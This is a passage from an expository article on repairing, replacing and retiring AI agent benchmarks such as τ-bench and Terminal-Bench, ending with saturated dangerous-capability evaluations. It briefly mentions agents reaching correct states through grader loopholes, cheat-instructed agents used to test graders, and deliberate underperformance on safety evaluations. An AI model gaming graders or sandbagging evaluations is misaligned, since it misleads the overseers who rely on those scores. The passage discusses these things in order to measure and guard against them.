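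It is harder to show that the correction changed the models' relative positions. GPT-5 went from 4.0 points behind Qwen3 to 20.4 points ahead, a swing of 24.4 points. If the two versions were unrelated sets of tasks, each run once, the standard error of that swing would be about 13 points, and the swing would narrowly miss the significance threshold. The true standard error is probably smaller because the versions share many tasks, but calculating it would require the results for each task.

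The corrected airline scores also match whole numbers of successes out of 147 runs but not out of 150, so one task's results may be missing. Omitting one task could have moved the scores by up to 2 points.

A simple ceiling doesn't explain the airline results. If the faulty tasks had reduced every model's score by the same proportion, dividing the original scores by 0.70 would predict the corrected ones. This gives 73% for Claude, close to its corrected score of 72.1%, but 65% for GPT-5, which is 14 points too low, and 70% for Qwen3, which is 12 points too high. On retail, dividing by 0.92 predicts all three models' corrected scores to within about 3 points. GPT-5 may have lost more on the original airline tasks because it followed the policy where the answer keys required agents to break it, though chance could also explain part of the difference.

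GPT-5's gain of 33.6 points may also be unusually large. Cuadron and colleagues say τ²-bench's airline tasks had the same faults, yet GPT-5 scored about 60% on them, both on the official leaderboard and in Inspect Evals, which used GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. HAL's Tool-Calling agent, by contrast, scored only 44% with GPT-5 on 41 of the original airline tasks. The size of the gain probably depends on the harness and the simulated customer as well as the corrections.

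### Did the tasks also become easier?

Cuadron and colleagues changed both the answer keys and the instructions, so higher scores could reflect fairer grading, easier tasks, or both. Naming the right credit card in the instructions removes an arbitrary source of failure. But if the new wording leads the simulated customer to mention the card before the agent asks, the agent no longer has to notice that there are two.

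Evaluators could separate these effects in two steps. They would first regrade the old conversations with the new keys, which measures the effect of the keys without running any agent. They would then run the agents with the new instructions and grade them with the new keys. Any further change in scores would come from the instructions or from variation between runs. Evaluators could also check how often the agent had to ask for a missing detail in each version. If agents asked less often and passed more often with the new instructions, the rewriting probably made the tasks easier.

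Cuadron and colleagues don't report this breakdown, but other researchers have removed the faulty tasks without rewriting any instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped the 24 airline tasks with faulty keys, kept the other 26, and ran every task five times.

The table compares 13 agents on two Princeton leaderboards, *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The averages and standard deviations are calculated from the published scores.

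| | All 50 tasks | 26 remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Average score | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Standard deviation between agents | 11.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Standard error of a 50% score, one run per task | 7.1 points | 9.8 points |

The average score rose by almost 18 points and the spread widened even though the instructions stayed the same. This makes it less likely that easier instructions explain the whole gain in τ-bench Verified, though they could still explain part of it. The 26 remaining tasks may also have been easier than the other 24 to begin with, since complicated requests give the people who write the answer keys more chances to make mistakes.

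If both leaderboards cover the same agents, the averages also imply a pass rate of about 25% on the 24 excluded tasks, so at least some of those tasks were possible. This is consistent with the estimated ceiling of 70%.

### Correcting tasks or deleting them

Deleting nearly half the tasks raised the standard error by 39%, from about 7 points to about 10, but it also widened the spread between agents by 38%. The smaller set therefore separates these 13 agents about as well as the full set did, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost nothing to the comparison. If the repaired tasks separate agents as well as the other 26 do, correcting them instead of deleting them would give the wider spread and keep the standard error at about 7 points. The smaller set would need 24 new tasks to reach the same precision.

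Deleting a task takes less agreement between reviewers than repairing it. They can remove the task about the phone approval because its answer is doubtful, without deciding whether the airline should cancel the booking. They can also finish in an afternoon, with no repairs to check for new mistakes. But deletion reduces coverage. In at least two of the 24 excluded tasks, a customer complains about a delay and the agent should refuse to pay compensation, a situation that matters to a real airline.

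A list of faulty answer keys also misses tasks that are faulty in other ways. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 airline instructions lacked detail. The clean subset leaves out only 24 tasks, so at least 7 of the 26 remaining tasks must have instructions that they considered too vague. Some of the deleted tasks were probably sound enough to keep, since the only fault in their keys was an unnecessary search or calculation.

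Faulty tasks can distort measures other than the pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after every task and compared these ratings with how often it succeeded. Their calibration score is 1 when confidence matches success. The average score over the 13 agents rose from 0.54 on the full set to 0.68 on the clean one. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and reports high confidence but is marked as failing because the answer key is wrong. The original benchmark therefore made agents appear worse at judging their own work than they were.

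Outcome consistency didn't improve, averaging 0.52 on both sets. This measure is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. An agent fails every run of a task whose answer key is impossible to match, so the task scores 1. A task that is ambiguous about which credit card to use lowers the score by making a reliable agent look erratic. Because these faults have opposite effects, correcting both could leave the average unchanged.

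### The fixes in τ³-bench

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which applies many of these corrections to the original τ-bench tasks. The company credits the Amazon audit and user-submitted changes, including several from Anthropic. According to the project's repository, which is still named tau2-bench after the previous version, τ³-bench includes more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. The fixes remove wrong actions from the answer keys, clarify ambiguous instructions, change constraints that no agent could satisfy and tell the simulated customer what to do when its first choice isn't available.

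Sierra's notes list fixes to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks from Yao and colleagues' set. The faults include payment methods that the customer doesn't have, missing reasons for a cancellation, and loopholes that let an agent reach the right final state by an unintended procedure. For the models that Sierra reran, airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points, while changes in retail scores ranged from a small fall to a rise of about 5.5 points. These results support the Amazon audit's main finding, that the faults had lowered airline scores much more than retail scores. They aren't fully independent evidence, because many of the fixes came from that audit.

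Agents still had room to improve after the corrections, but newer models have since made much of that improvement. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Correcting a benchmark can therefore bring it closer to saturation by letting capable agents' scores reflect their ability.

### Audits that examine only failures

The easiest way to find faulty tasks is to read an agent's failed runs and check whether the agent was right. This finds graders that reject correct work but misses those that accept incorrect work, so the corrections mostly raise scores.

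Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. In 6 of the passed runs the grader missed a mistake, and in 10 of the 40 failed runs the agent's work was correct. The agent therefore completed 64 tasks correctly. An auditor who examines only the failures adds 10 and gets 70, which is further from the correct count than the original 60.

In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task that involves fixing a document's layout, the grader accepted wrong results because the software environment hadn't been built properly, which left it no correct version to compare with. Buchanan and colleagues report that the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Another task requires one file that works as both a Python and a C program, and repairing that task raised the pass rate from 5% to 80%. Auditors who read only failures would probably have found the second fault but not the first.

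When Yao and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on the 115 retail tasks, they examined the 40 runs that failed. They traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they corrected, and attributed the other 36 to the agent. Cuadron and colleagues later read every task and corrected 18 retail keys. Some of those changes were cosmetic, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the later review found faults that the first had missed. Like the first review, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had trouble with.

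The faults an audit finds also depend on which models' failures the auditors read. AI developers study their own models closely and report the faults they find, as Anthropic did for τ-bench. Terminal-Bench's maintainers credit another developer, Z.AI, with work that contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1. These reports are valuable, but they are likely to concentrate on faults that lower the scores of the developer's own models. A rival's model may be failing other faulty tasks that nobody has examined. Maintainers can reduce this bias by reviewing runs from several agents without knowing which model produced each run.

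Reading every task, as Cuadron and colleagues did, is better but can still miss weaknesses in the grader. *Veritas* (2026), a paper about a program that writes and checks graders, describes a test of τ²-bench's graders with a reference solution, other correct solutions, slightly wrong ones and an agent that does nothing. The grader judged all of these correctly on 89 tasks, but it gave the do-nothing agent full marks on 23 others. Correcting a key can create this problem. After the $150 certificate is removed from the key for the delay complaint, the right outcome is to leave the records unchanged, so the do-nothing agent passes.

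When a benchmark is too large to read in full, a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many tasks are faulty. *SALUS* (2026) applies this method to BIRD, a test in which models turn questions into database queries. Its reviewers checked 200 of the 1,534 development tasks and found 68 faulty ones, or 34% (95% interval about 27% to 41%). BIRD's maintainers then released their own update, which changed only 21 of the 68, so at least 23.5% of the sample was still faulty. Because the sample was random, it can be used to estimate how many faults remain in the whole set as well as how many the maintainers found.

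### Linking old scores to new ones

After a correction, some systems have scores only on the old version. Developers may have withdrawn these systems, or nobody may want to pay to run them again. Evaluators can still compare them with newer systems if the two versions share some tasks, or if enough other systems have scores on both.

In a hypothetical example, maintainers have corrected 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Agent A was tested on the old version and agent B on the new one.

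| | 60 unchanged tasks | 40 corrected tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, old version | 42 passed (70%) | 16 passed (40%) | 58% |
| Agent B, new version | 45 passed (75%) | 32 passed (80%) | 77% |

The totals differ by 19 points, but B leads by only 5 on the tasks that were the same for both agents. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, assuming the two results are independent, so B may not be better. To estimate A's score on the new version, an evaluator can assume that A, like B, would do 5 points better on the corrected tasks than on the unchanged ones. A would then pass 30 of the 40 corrected tasks, for a total of 72%.

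This method needs results for each task, which few leaderboards publish. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page has them for 31 sets of results on τ²-bench, a benchmark it also labels as saturated. The method works best when most tasks have stayed the same. Sierra's fixes left about 88 retail tasks unchanged but only 23 airline tasks, and a score on 23 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points.

A task is unchanged only if everything that affects the agent stays the same. All of τ-bench's airline tasks share one policy document, so rewording a rule to close a loophole alters the prompt for all 50, even those whose instruction and answer key stay the same. Changing the simulated customer has a similar effect. Old tasks are also more likely to have leaked into training data. If one model trained on them and another didn't, the first model's lead on the unchanged tasks overstates its improvement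 over the second.

If every task has changed, evaluators can run several systems on both versions and use the average change to convert other scores. Suppose three agents score 50%, 58% and 62% on the old version and 66%, 75% and 80% on the new one. Their gains are 16, 17 and 18 points, an average of 17, so an old score of 54% converts to about 71%.

The scores that Cuadron and colleagues report show that estimating a model's corrected score from other models' average gain can fail. On the airline tasks, Claude and Qwen3 gained an average of 15 points, which would put GPT-5 at about 60%, but it scored 78.9%. Predicting Qwen3's score from the other two models gives about 77%, which is 18 points too high. On the retail tasks, the same calculation is never wrong by more than 6 points. The method works if the faults affected all systems in roughly the same way, and evaluators can check this by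 predicting the score of a system whose new result they already know. On the airline tasks, the only safe way to get a corrected score is to run the model again.

### Version labels and published re-grades

A 2025 model that scored 62% on the original airline tasks and a 2026 model that scores 80% on the corrected ones might be equally good, because Sierra's corrections alone raised scores by 14 to 20 points. Readers can recognize this only if both scores are reported with the task version. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, specifies, for example, that it used the corrected airline and retail tasks and the original telecom ones, because the latest release had not changed telecom.

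A result that mentions only "τ-bench" could come from several different sets of tasks. Both τ²-bench and τ³-bench install under the package name tau2, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench* guide warns that they can't run in the same environment. The tasks may also differ slightly between distributions. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) contains 375 tasks, of which 114 are telecom and 97 are banking. That leaves 164 for airline and retail, one fewer than in the original τ-bench.

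Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to tell users what to do with their old results:

- If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, they have to run their agents again. Such updates change what the agent encounters, for example its instructions, tools, time limit or set of tasks.
- If the second number changes, they can keep the old runs but have to grade them again, because only the grader is different.
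- If the third number changes, the old scores still hold. The update may have corrected only the documentation.

Under this scheme, accepting both cancellation reasons in a retail task would change the second number, and naming the credit card in an instruction would change the first. τ-bench Verified contains changes of both kinds, so complete scores for it can't be computed from the old conversations. A customer who knew which card to use would have given the agent a different answer, and the rest of the conversation might have gone differently.

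When only the answer keys have changed, maintainers can re-grade saved runs and publish the results, which gives even withdrawn models a score on the new version at almost no cost. Total scores aren't enough, because re-grading can go wrong, as it did on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. If the maintainers also list the changed results with the old and new keys, readers who think the airline should not have cancelled the booking because of a phone call can restore the old key for that task and recalculate the scores.

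## Producing new tasks to replace old ones

Corrections don't help once agents have mastered or memorised a benchmark's tasks. Maintainers then need new tasks of the same kind. They can use a program to assemble tasks from parts, collect recent examples of real work, look for tasks that current models fail, or ask experts to write a harder set. New tests are plentiful. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, counted 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluation materials between January 2022 and August 2026, or about 260 a month. It is harder to produce tasks that are sound, unfamiliar to the models and informative about the strongest models.

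### Generating tasks by program

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent talks a customer through repairs to a phone, come from a program. Its authors wrote a list of small faults, each with code that causes the fault, code that works out the repair and code that checks the result. They put faults that can't occur together in the same group, which gave 15 groups. Sierra describes the main steps, and *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unsigned guide to the benchmark's code, fills in the details:

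1. The program picks at most one fault from each group. Suppose it picks "airplane mode is on" and "mobile data is off".
2. It creates a working phone and customer account, sets the customer's name, number and location, and runs the code that causes the two faults.
3. It runs the repair code, which inspects the broken phone and returns the tool calls that would fix it. Here the customer has to switch airplane mode off and mobile data on. In other tasks the agent makes some of the calls, for instance to enable roaming on the account.
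4. It creates a second phone and account, confirms that they work, breaks them in the same way and replays the repairs. The task is valid if all the checks then pass, for example if mobile data is on and a speed test gives an excellent result.

Sierra also verified, more strictly than is usual for hand-written tasks, that the problem persists until the last repair, so every step in the answer is necessary.

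Some faults cannot be repaired. If the customer's SIM card is locked with a PIN, for example, the agent should transfer the customer to a human, and the grader checks that it did. The program produced 32 tasks of this kind, and the silent agent that passed 19 of τ-bench's airline tasks would fail them.

Combining faults from a short list yields many tasks. Five independent faults form 10 pairs and 10 sets of three, which gives 20 tasks with two or three faults each. If a group of two alternative faults replaces each of the five, and a task uses at most one fault from each group, the number rises to 10 × 2² + 10 × 2³ = 120. Sierra generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups and chose 114 of them, with two to nine faults each, balanced across three kinds of complaint.

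The 20 tasks in the small example still need only five different repairs. An agent that can do three of them passes the 4 tasks that involve no others, or 20%. With four repairs it passes 10 tasks, or 50%, and learning the fifth doubles its score to 100%. Because the task results are so closely related, the usual standard error is too small.

Telecom scores rose quickly. In June 2025, the four models Sierra tested scored between 34% and about 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, scored about 95%. The increase could reflect a general improvement in following procedures, practice on similar tasks, or both. Generating another 114 tasks from the same faults would show whether a model had memorised particular tasks, but not whether it had learned the pattern behind all of them, because the tools, the policy and the list of repairs would stay the same. Producing more tasks with the program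 doesn't solve this problem, which fits the finding that benchmarks built from templates saturate about as often as others.

Combining existing faults can make the tasks longer, however. If an agent completes each repair with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a task with m repairs with probability q^m. Agents with q = 0.99 and q = 0.97 pass 98% and 94% of tasks with two repairs, a gap of 4 percentage points. With nine repairs, they pass 91% and 76%, a gap of 15 points. Longer combinations can therefore separate agents again, but they measure how consistently agents complete a long series of familiar repairs. Testing whether an agent can diagnose an unfamiliar problem requires writing new faults.

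Replaying the repairs also proves only that the tools can fix the phone. The simulated customer may still make a mistake that prevents the agent from succeeding. Sierra had people read 50 telecom conversations, and they found such mistakes in 3 of them (6%), compared with 12% in the hand-written retail tasks. With so few conversations, the true telecom rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

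A program can also renew old tasks by changing the setup in which agents attempt them. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* takes 802 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam and runs them in stages, adding tools, written skills or specialist helper agents at each stage. The tasks stay the same, and no language model helps build the stages. Some leading agents failed tasks they had previously solved, although their models hadn't changed. In the worst case, which involved helper agents, the measure of how well they kept earlier abilities fell by 34.7%. This method reveals, with little effort, a weakness that the original benchmarks missed, but a model that has memorised the answers to the original tasks keeps some of its advantage.

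### Collecting recent work

Maintainers can avoid contamination by using only work that people did after a model's training ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do this with bug fixes from public software projects. Much as in the original SWE-bench, a pipeline finds a fix, restores the project to its state just before the fix, and runs the project's tests. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass afterwards, which shows that the task is possible and that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

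The main fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified was that its tests rejected some correct fixes. A pipeline that collects new tasks every month can repeat that fault in each batch, and nobody has time to give every batch a review that takes six engineers per task.

The difficulty of new tasks may change even though the collection procedure stays constant. Suppose a benchmark adds 50 tasks a month and the best agent's score falls from 60% on one month's batch to 48% on the next. The new tasks may be harder, or the agent may have seen some of the older ones in training. Chance could also explain the fall, because the standard error of the difference between two batches of 50 is about 10 points. An unchanged model whose training ended before the earliest batch can serve as a control, but its scores are just as noisy, so evaluators may need to combine several months of results.

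New tasks also go out of date, because a fair comparison of two models can use only tasks newer than both models' training data. If the newer model's training ended two months ago and the benchmark gains 50 tasks a month, evaluators have only 100 usable tasks, even if the benchmark contains thousands.

New tasks don't prevent ties between models that are equally good at the work. LiveBench, which is regularly updated, had the highest saturation index of the five benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues gave worked figures.

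Companies can collect tasks from their own private code, which is much less likely to be in the training data of outside models. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that did this for five groups of developers. A language-model agent writes database queries that select recent changes to the company's production code, and the system turns the changes into a candidate benchmark. It then runs several models on the candidate. Some of these models are already known to be stronger than others, so a candidate that fails to reflect the difference is suspect. The agent looks for the cause, edits its queries, prompts or settings, and tries again. People review the work at set points.

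Shahidi and colleagues tested these checks on benchmarks that should fail. The checks rejected a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders. When the researchers shuffled the models' labels, so that there was no true order to recover, at most 1.4% of randomly redrawn candidates passed. The checks catch gross faults without anyone labelling individual tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that a benchmark can pass them and still be invalid.

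Choosing tasks because they give the expected ranking can also hide real findings. If a generally weaker model is better at one team's code, the system may treat that useful result as a fault and edit the tasks to remove it. The method is safer for ranking new models than for checking existing beliefs about old ones.

### Searching for tasks that models fail

On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people tried to write short language problems that a model would get wrong, and they saw at once whether they had succeeded. Other people checked the intended answers, and problems that the model got wrong but the checkers got right went into the next test. Researchers could then train a better model and begin another round with the same type of problem.

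Keeping only the tasks that one model fails ensures that the new set is hard for that model, so the set is a poor basis for comparing it with others. Suppose agents A and B each solve 80% of a pool of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the maintainers keep only the tasks that A failed, A scores 0% on the new set and B still scores 80%, although they are equally good. Real agents fail many of the same tasks and sometimes pass on a second attempt, so the distortion is smaller, but it still puts A at a disadvantage. Maintainers can reduce it by using models from several developers to select tasks and by leaving those models out of the ranking.

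Keeping only the tasks that a model fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. If a pool of 1,000 tasks contains 100 impossible ones and 900 sound ones, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks fails 180 of them, plus the 100 impossible ones. If the maintainers keep only these 280 tasks, the share of impossible tasks rises from 10% to 36%. This is probably one reason OpenAI found faults in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had trouble with.

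Few benchmark builders now run Dynabench-style rounds, but many still choose tasks that current models fail. Terminal-Bench asked contributors to version 3.0 for tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 objects to the common advice, which SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press has also given, to make launch scores as low as possible. shash42 recommends that builders instead consider every way someone could raise the score, because developers will eventually find the easiest. This is good advice for a benchmark that people will optimise against for a year. A low launch score shows only that current models fail, and they may fail because of a hidden requirement that later models will guess.

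### Harder tasks from experts

Experts can make tasks harder in ways that matter for the work, such as by giving the agent less guidance or a larger project. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The typical request is 148 words long, but the typical solution changes 471 lines of code. The agent earns partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, but it cannot pass if it fails certain checks that a project's maintainers would also insist on.

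Each task's grader must give full marks to the engineer's own solution and zero to both the untouched project and a change that does nothing. Just under half the tasks have further controls, including an alternative correct solution, a lazy one and one designed to trick the grader. The alternative correct solution matters most for fairness because it can reveal tests as narrow as those in SWE-bench Verified.

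Experts have renewed the tasks in the Terminal-Bench series several times. Outside contributors write most of the tasks, and each release has changed the set in a different way.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | A harder set of 89 tasks with more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | The same 89 tasks, with 28 repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 harder tasks from seven fields, including work outside programming |
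| 4.0 | By October 2026 | 8 tasks removed and 19 repaired, leaving 66, with a limit of eight hours on every task |

In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) wanted version 2.0 to keep up with better agents and to replace tasks that didn't work reliably. One task in version 1.0 was to download a YouTube video, but a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

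Six months later, Terminal-Bench released version 2.1 to repair faults in the new set. Nine tasks relied on outside software or services that had changed since the set's release. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different database system.

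For version 3.0, people and language models reviewed each proposed task. The team then tested the task by running a leading agent, the reference solution and an agent instructed to cheat. The grader runs on a separate machine image that the agent can't reach, and the team keeps the agent's finished files to regrade them if the tests change. Agents have open internet access but are told not to look for solutions. Terminal-Bench calls that instruction surprisingly effective, but it relies on the agent to obey.

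The release had 74 tasks, short of its target of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of them, above the intended maximum of 30%. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) labelled it an alpha, or unfinished, version whose tasks would continue to change.

Version 4.0 is mostly maintenance. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because they were saturated, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public and two because of unresolved faults or technical problems. It counts a task as saturated if every model of the latest generation, including the small ones, solves it in five out of five attempts. This rule is strict, because even if six models each pass a task 98% of the time, there is only a 55% chance that all 30 attempts succeed. The rule therefore keeps many tasks that no longer help rank the best agents, but it rarely removes one that still distinguishes weaker agents.

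Removing saturated tasks lowers scores even if agents and the remaining tasks stay the same. An agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks, or 34%, scores 23 out of 72, or 32%, without the two easiest. The repairs and the longer time limit tend to raise scores, so nobody can tell from the totals alone how much an agent has improved since version 3.0.

In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) also introduced three Challenges, each a single very large project. Solving a Challenge is a milestone, but one task can't rank agents with any precision, and the team intends to keep the main series for ranking.

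### Whether new tasks separate agents again

Terminal-Bench 3.0 offers one of the few direct comparisons between versions, because the team ran six models on both 2.1 and 3.0. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. With one run per task and the usual formula, that is 0.8 standard errors on the old version and 1.7 on the new one. The new gap is still below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, although repeated runs and a task-by-task comparison could raise it above that threshold.

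Most of the improvement in separation comes from Fable 5. The range across all six models grew from 9.2 points on version 2.1 to 19.5 on version 3.0, but without Fable 5 it grew only from 4.7 to 6.8. The new tasks separated a leading group from the rest but did not establish which model was first, because Fable 5 (33.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) tied at the top.

The results of ExpertCrowd-SWE follow a similar pattern. Over five runs of each task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 40.0%, and the last three models were tied at 32% to 34%. The 17-point gap between second and third place is large for a coding benchmark, but Pigott also gives partial credit, so finer grading may have contributed to the gap as much as the new tasks did. It is clearer that the benchmark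 leaves room for improvement, since no model earned full credit in all five runs on 80 of the 100 tasks.

New tasks can therefore restore some separation, and these results give no reason to doubt that it is real. But the rapid progress on DeepSWE suggests that it may not last long.

Replacement can also make a benchmark less precise, because expert tasks are expensive and new sets therefore tend to be small. Terminal-Bench shrank from 89 tasks in version 2.0 to 66 in version 4.0, which increases the standard error of a 50% score from 5.3 points to 6.2. A gap between two agents then has to be 16% larger to be equally statistically significant.

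The most serious objection to new tasks is that they have had less use. Merrill and Shaw wrote that several AI companies and data suppliers considered the tasks in version 2.0 among the best they had seen, but the team later repaired 31% of them. Version 3.0 went through a more elaborate review, yet within a few months the team had repaired 19 of its 74 tasks, or 26%, for version 4.0. These figures include small corrections and partly reflect how hard the team looks for faults. Still, they suggest that careful review before release misses faults in about a quarter of tasks this complicated.

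SWE-bench Pro is a worse case, because OpenAI stopped recommending it after less than five months over faulty tasks. Anyone who had switched from SWE-bench Verified had left a benchmark whose faults researchers had studied for two years for one whose faults they were only beginning to find.

### The pace of replacement

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page shows how quickly one independent tester replaces its benchmarks. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, released by October 2026, combines nine evaluations, and fourteen others are listed as legacy. The legacy list includes MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, but also Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was released in May 2026, and the banking tasks from τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March. Terminal-Bench 3.0 appears in neither list, so the index seems to have gone straight from Terminal-Bench 2.1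 to 4.0.

Four of the nine current evaluations are new editions of legacy ones. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 replaced earlier versions, and HLE-Diamond is a 1,000-question edition of Humanity's Last Exam. The index now uses only a hard subset of 40 problems from the second version of CritPt, a science benchmark. Replacement benchmarks often keep the original's name and general purpose but have harder tasks.

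Artificial Analysis may move a benchmark to its legacy list for reasons other than saturation. It ranks the strongest models, so it may drop a test that would still be useful for comparing cheap ones, or one that a better version has made redundant. Even so, a company that chose a product by its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May would have had trouble finding comparable scores for new models by the end of the year. New benchmarks are also hard to develop. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but people know much better how to do that than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

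### Choosing between repair, replacement and retirement

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) says that the tasks in a new agent benchmark should reflect work of real business or industrial value and be written or specified by experts in the field. They should fall within what Steunebrink calls the frontier difficulty band, neither trivial nor hopeless for the best models. The results should help diagnose an agent's weaknesses, not just provide an average. Before release, builders should test the grading with human judges and submit control answers whose correct grades they already know.

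These are standards for building a benchmark, but they also help with deciding what to do with an old one. If the work is still valuable and the difficulty is right but the control answers get the wrong grades, the benchmark needs repair. If only the difficulty is wrong, it needs new tasks. If nobody values the work any more, neither repair nor harder tasks will help. Contamination and ties below the ceiling need separate treatment:

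| What the maintainers find | Best response |
|---|---|
| The grader makes mistakes, but the sound tasks still separate agents | Repair the faulty tasks |
| The best agents pass nearly all the sound tasks | Add or substitute harder tasks |
| Models have memorised tasks or answers | Substitute new tasks and keep most of them private |
| The best agents are tied well below the attainable ceiling | Keep the benchmark, and add tasks or finer grading |
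| The work no longer matters, or another benchmark measures it better | Retire the benchmark |

Maintainers should look for faulty tasks before writing new ones. A quick test is to set aside the tasks that reviewers have found faulty and compare the agents on the rest. In τ-bench, the remaining airline tasks still separated the agents, which was a good reason to repair the faulty ones. If the remaining tasks don't separate the agents and nearly all the agents pass them, repairs will only bring the scores closer to 100%.

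SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests and had leaked. Rewriting the tests would have made the grading fairer, but models would still have memorized the projects' fixes. OpenAI therefore had good reason to stop using it, even though the replacement it recommended turned out badly. Before recommending a successor, a developer could audit a random sample of its tasks. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain about 15 of them on average, and the chance of finding fewer than 5 is well under 1%.

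Developers can revise a benchmark task by task instead of replacing all of it. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team repaired some tasks, removed others and kept the rest, and it now considers continuous updating a better strategy than building each version from scratch. This approach preserves the work put into sound tasks, and agents need new runs only on the tasks that have changed. It also makes drift easier, because small changes can add up to a different test that nobody decided to create.

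Redundancy is a reason to retire a benchmark even if it works. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on training a language model, chose benchmarks to track the model's progress. It started with popular ones, because a score is hard to interpret if nobody else reports results on that benchmark. It then considered how noisy each one was, how well it separated models, whether scores rose steadily during training, and whether it ranked models the same way as another benchmark. It left out MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, because it kept a cleaner variant of each.

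A developer who needs a few informative tests can apply these criteria directly. The maintainer of a public benchmark also has to consider its other users, because a benchmark that no longer ranks the best models may still be the only one with comparable scores for smaller models. In that case, the maintainer can remove it from the main leaderboard, keep the tasks and grader available, and run several current models on both the old benchmark and its successor before support ends.

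## Saturated evaluations in safety decisions

When a leaderboard saturates, buyers can no longer use it to choose between the best agents, but the agents are still good. Saturation matters more when a developer uses a test to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A low score supports that conclusion, but a score near the ceiling removes the support without showing how dangerous the model is.

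### The argument from a low score

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic calls tests of this kind rule-out evaluations. The reasoning behind them has three premises:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would reach a certain score on the test.
2. The evaluators gave this model a full chance to show what it can do.
3. This model scored below that level.

If all three are true, the model lacks the ability.

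It is hard to check how well a test score reflects a dangerous ability, because a proper check would require a model known to be dangerous. A low score can understate the danger if faulty tasks reject correct work or if the test demands more than an attacker needs. A model that can't carry out a whole attack might still help a skilled person with the one step they couldn't manage. Anthropic says it has only a limited understanding of who would build biological weapons and which abilities would matter to them, partly because the relevant information is restricted.

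The set-up, including the token limit, affects whether a model can show its full ability, as AISI found with The Last Ones, its earlier simulated network attack. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. A model can also score low because it refuses dangerous requests, so Anthropic tests versions without safety training and counts the highest score any version achieves. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out, and Anthropic investigates it separately.

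The measured score also has a margin of error. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 8 of 20 tasks, or 40%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the model's true pass rate could easily be above 50%.

If the model does reach the level, the argument no longer applies, but that doesn't show the model is dangerous. The test may measure something necessary but not sufficient for the danger, as when a model knows a lot of virology but can't design a workable experiment. Anthropic therefore has separate rule-in evaluations, which require consistent success on more demanding tasks. Even then, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence.

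A high score can still be evidence of danger, depending on how many harmless models would also achieve it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would reach the level 95% of the time. If 30% of models without the ability would reach it too, a low score reduces the chance of danger to under 1%, and a high score raises it to 26%:

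0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

If 90% of models without the ability would reach the level, a high score leaves the estimate at about 10.5%, almost where it started. This happens as ordinary models improve while the test stays the same. The evaluators are left with roughly the opinion they held before the test, which should probably be less optimistic for a more generally capable model than it was for the previous one.

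### What replaced the benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.6

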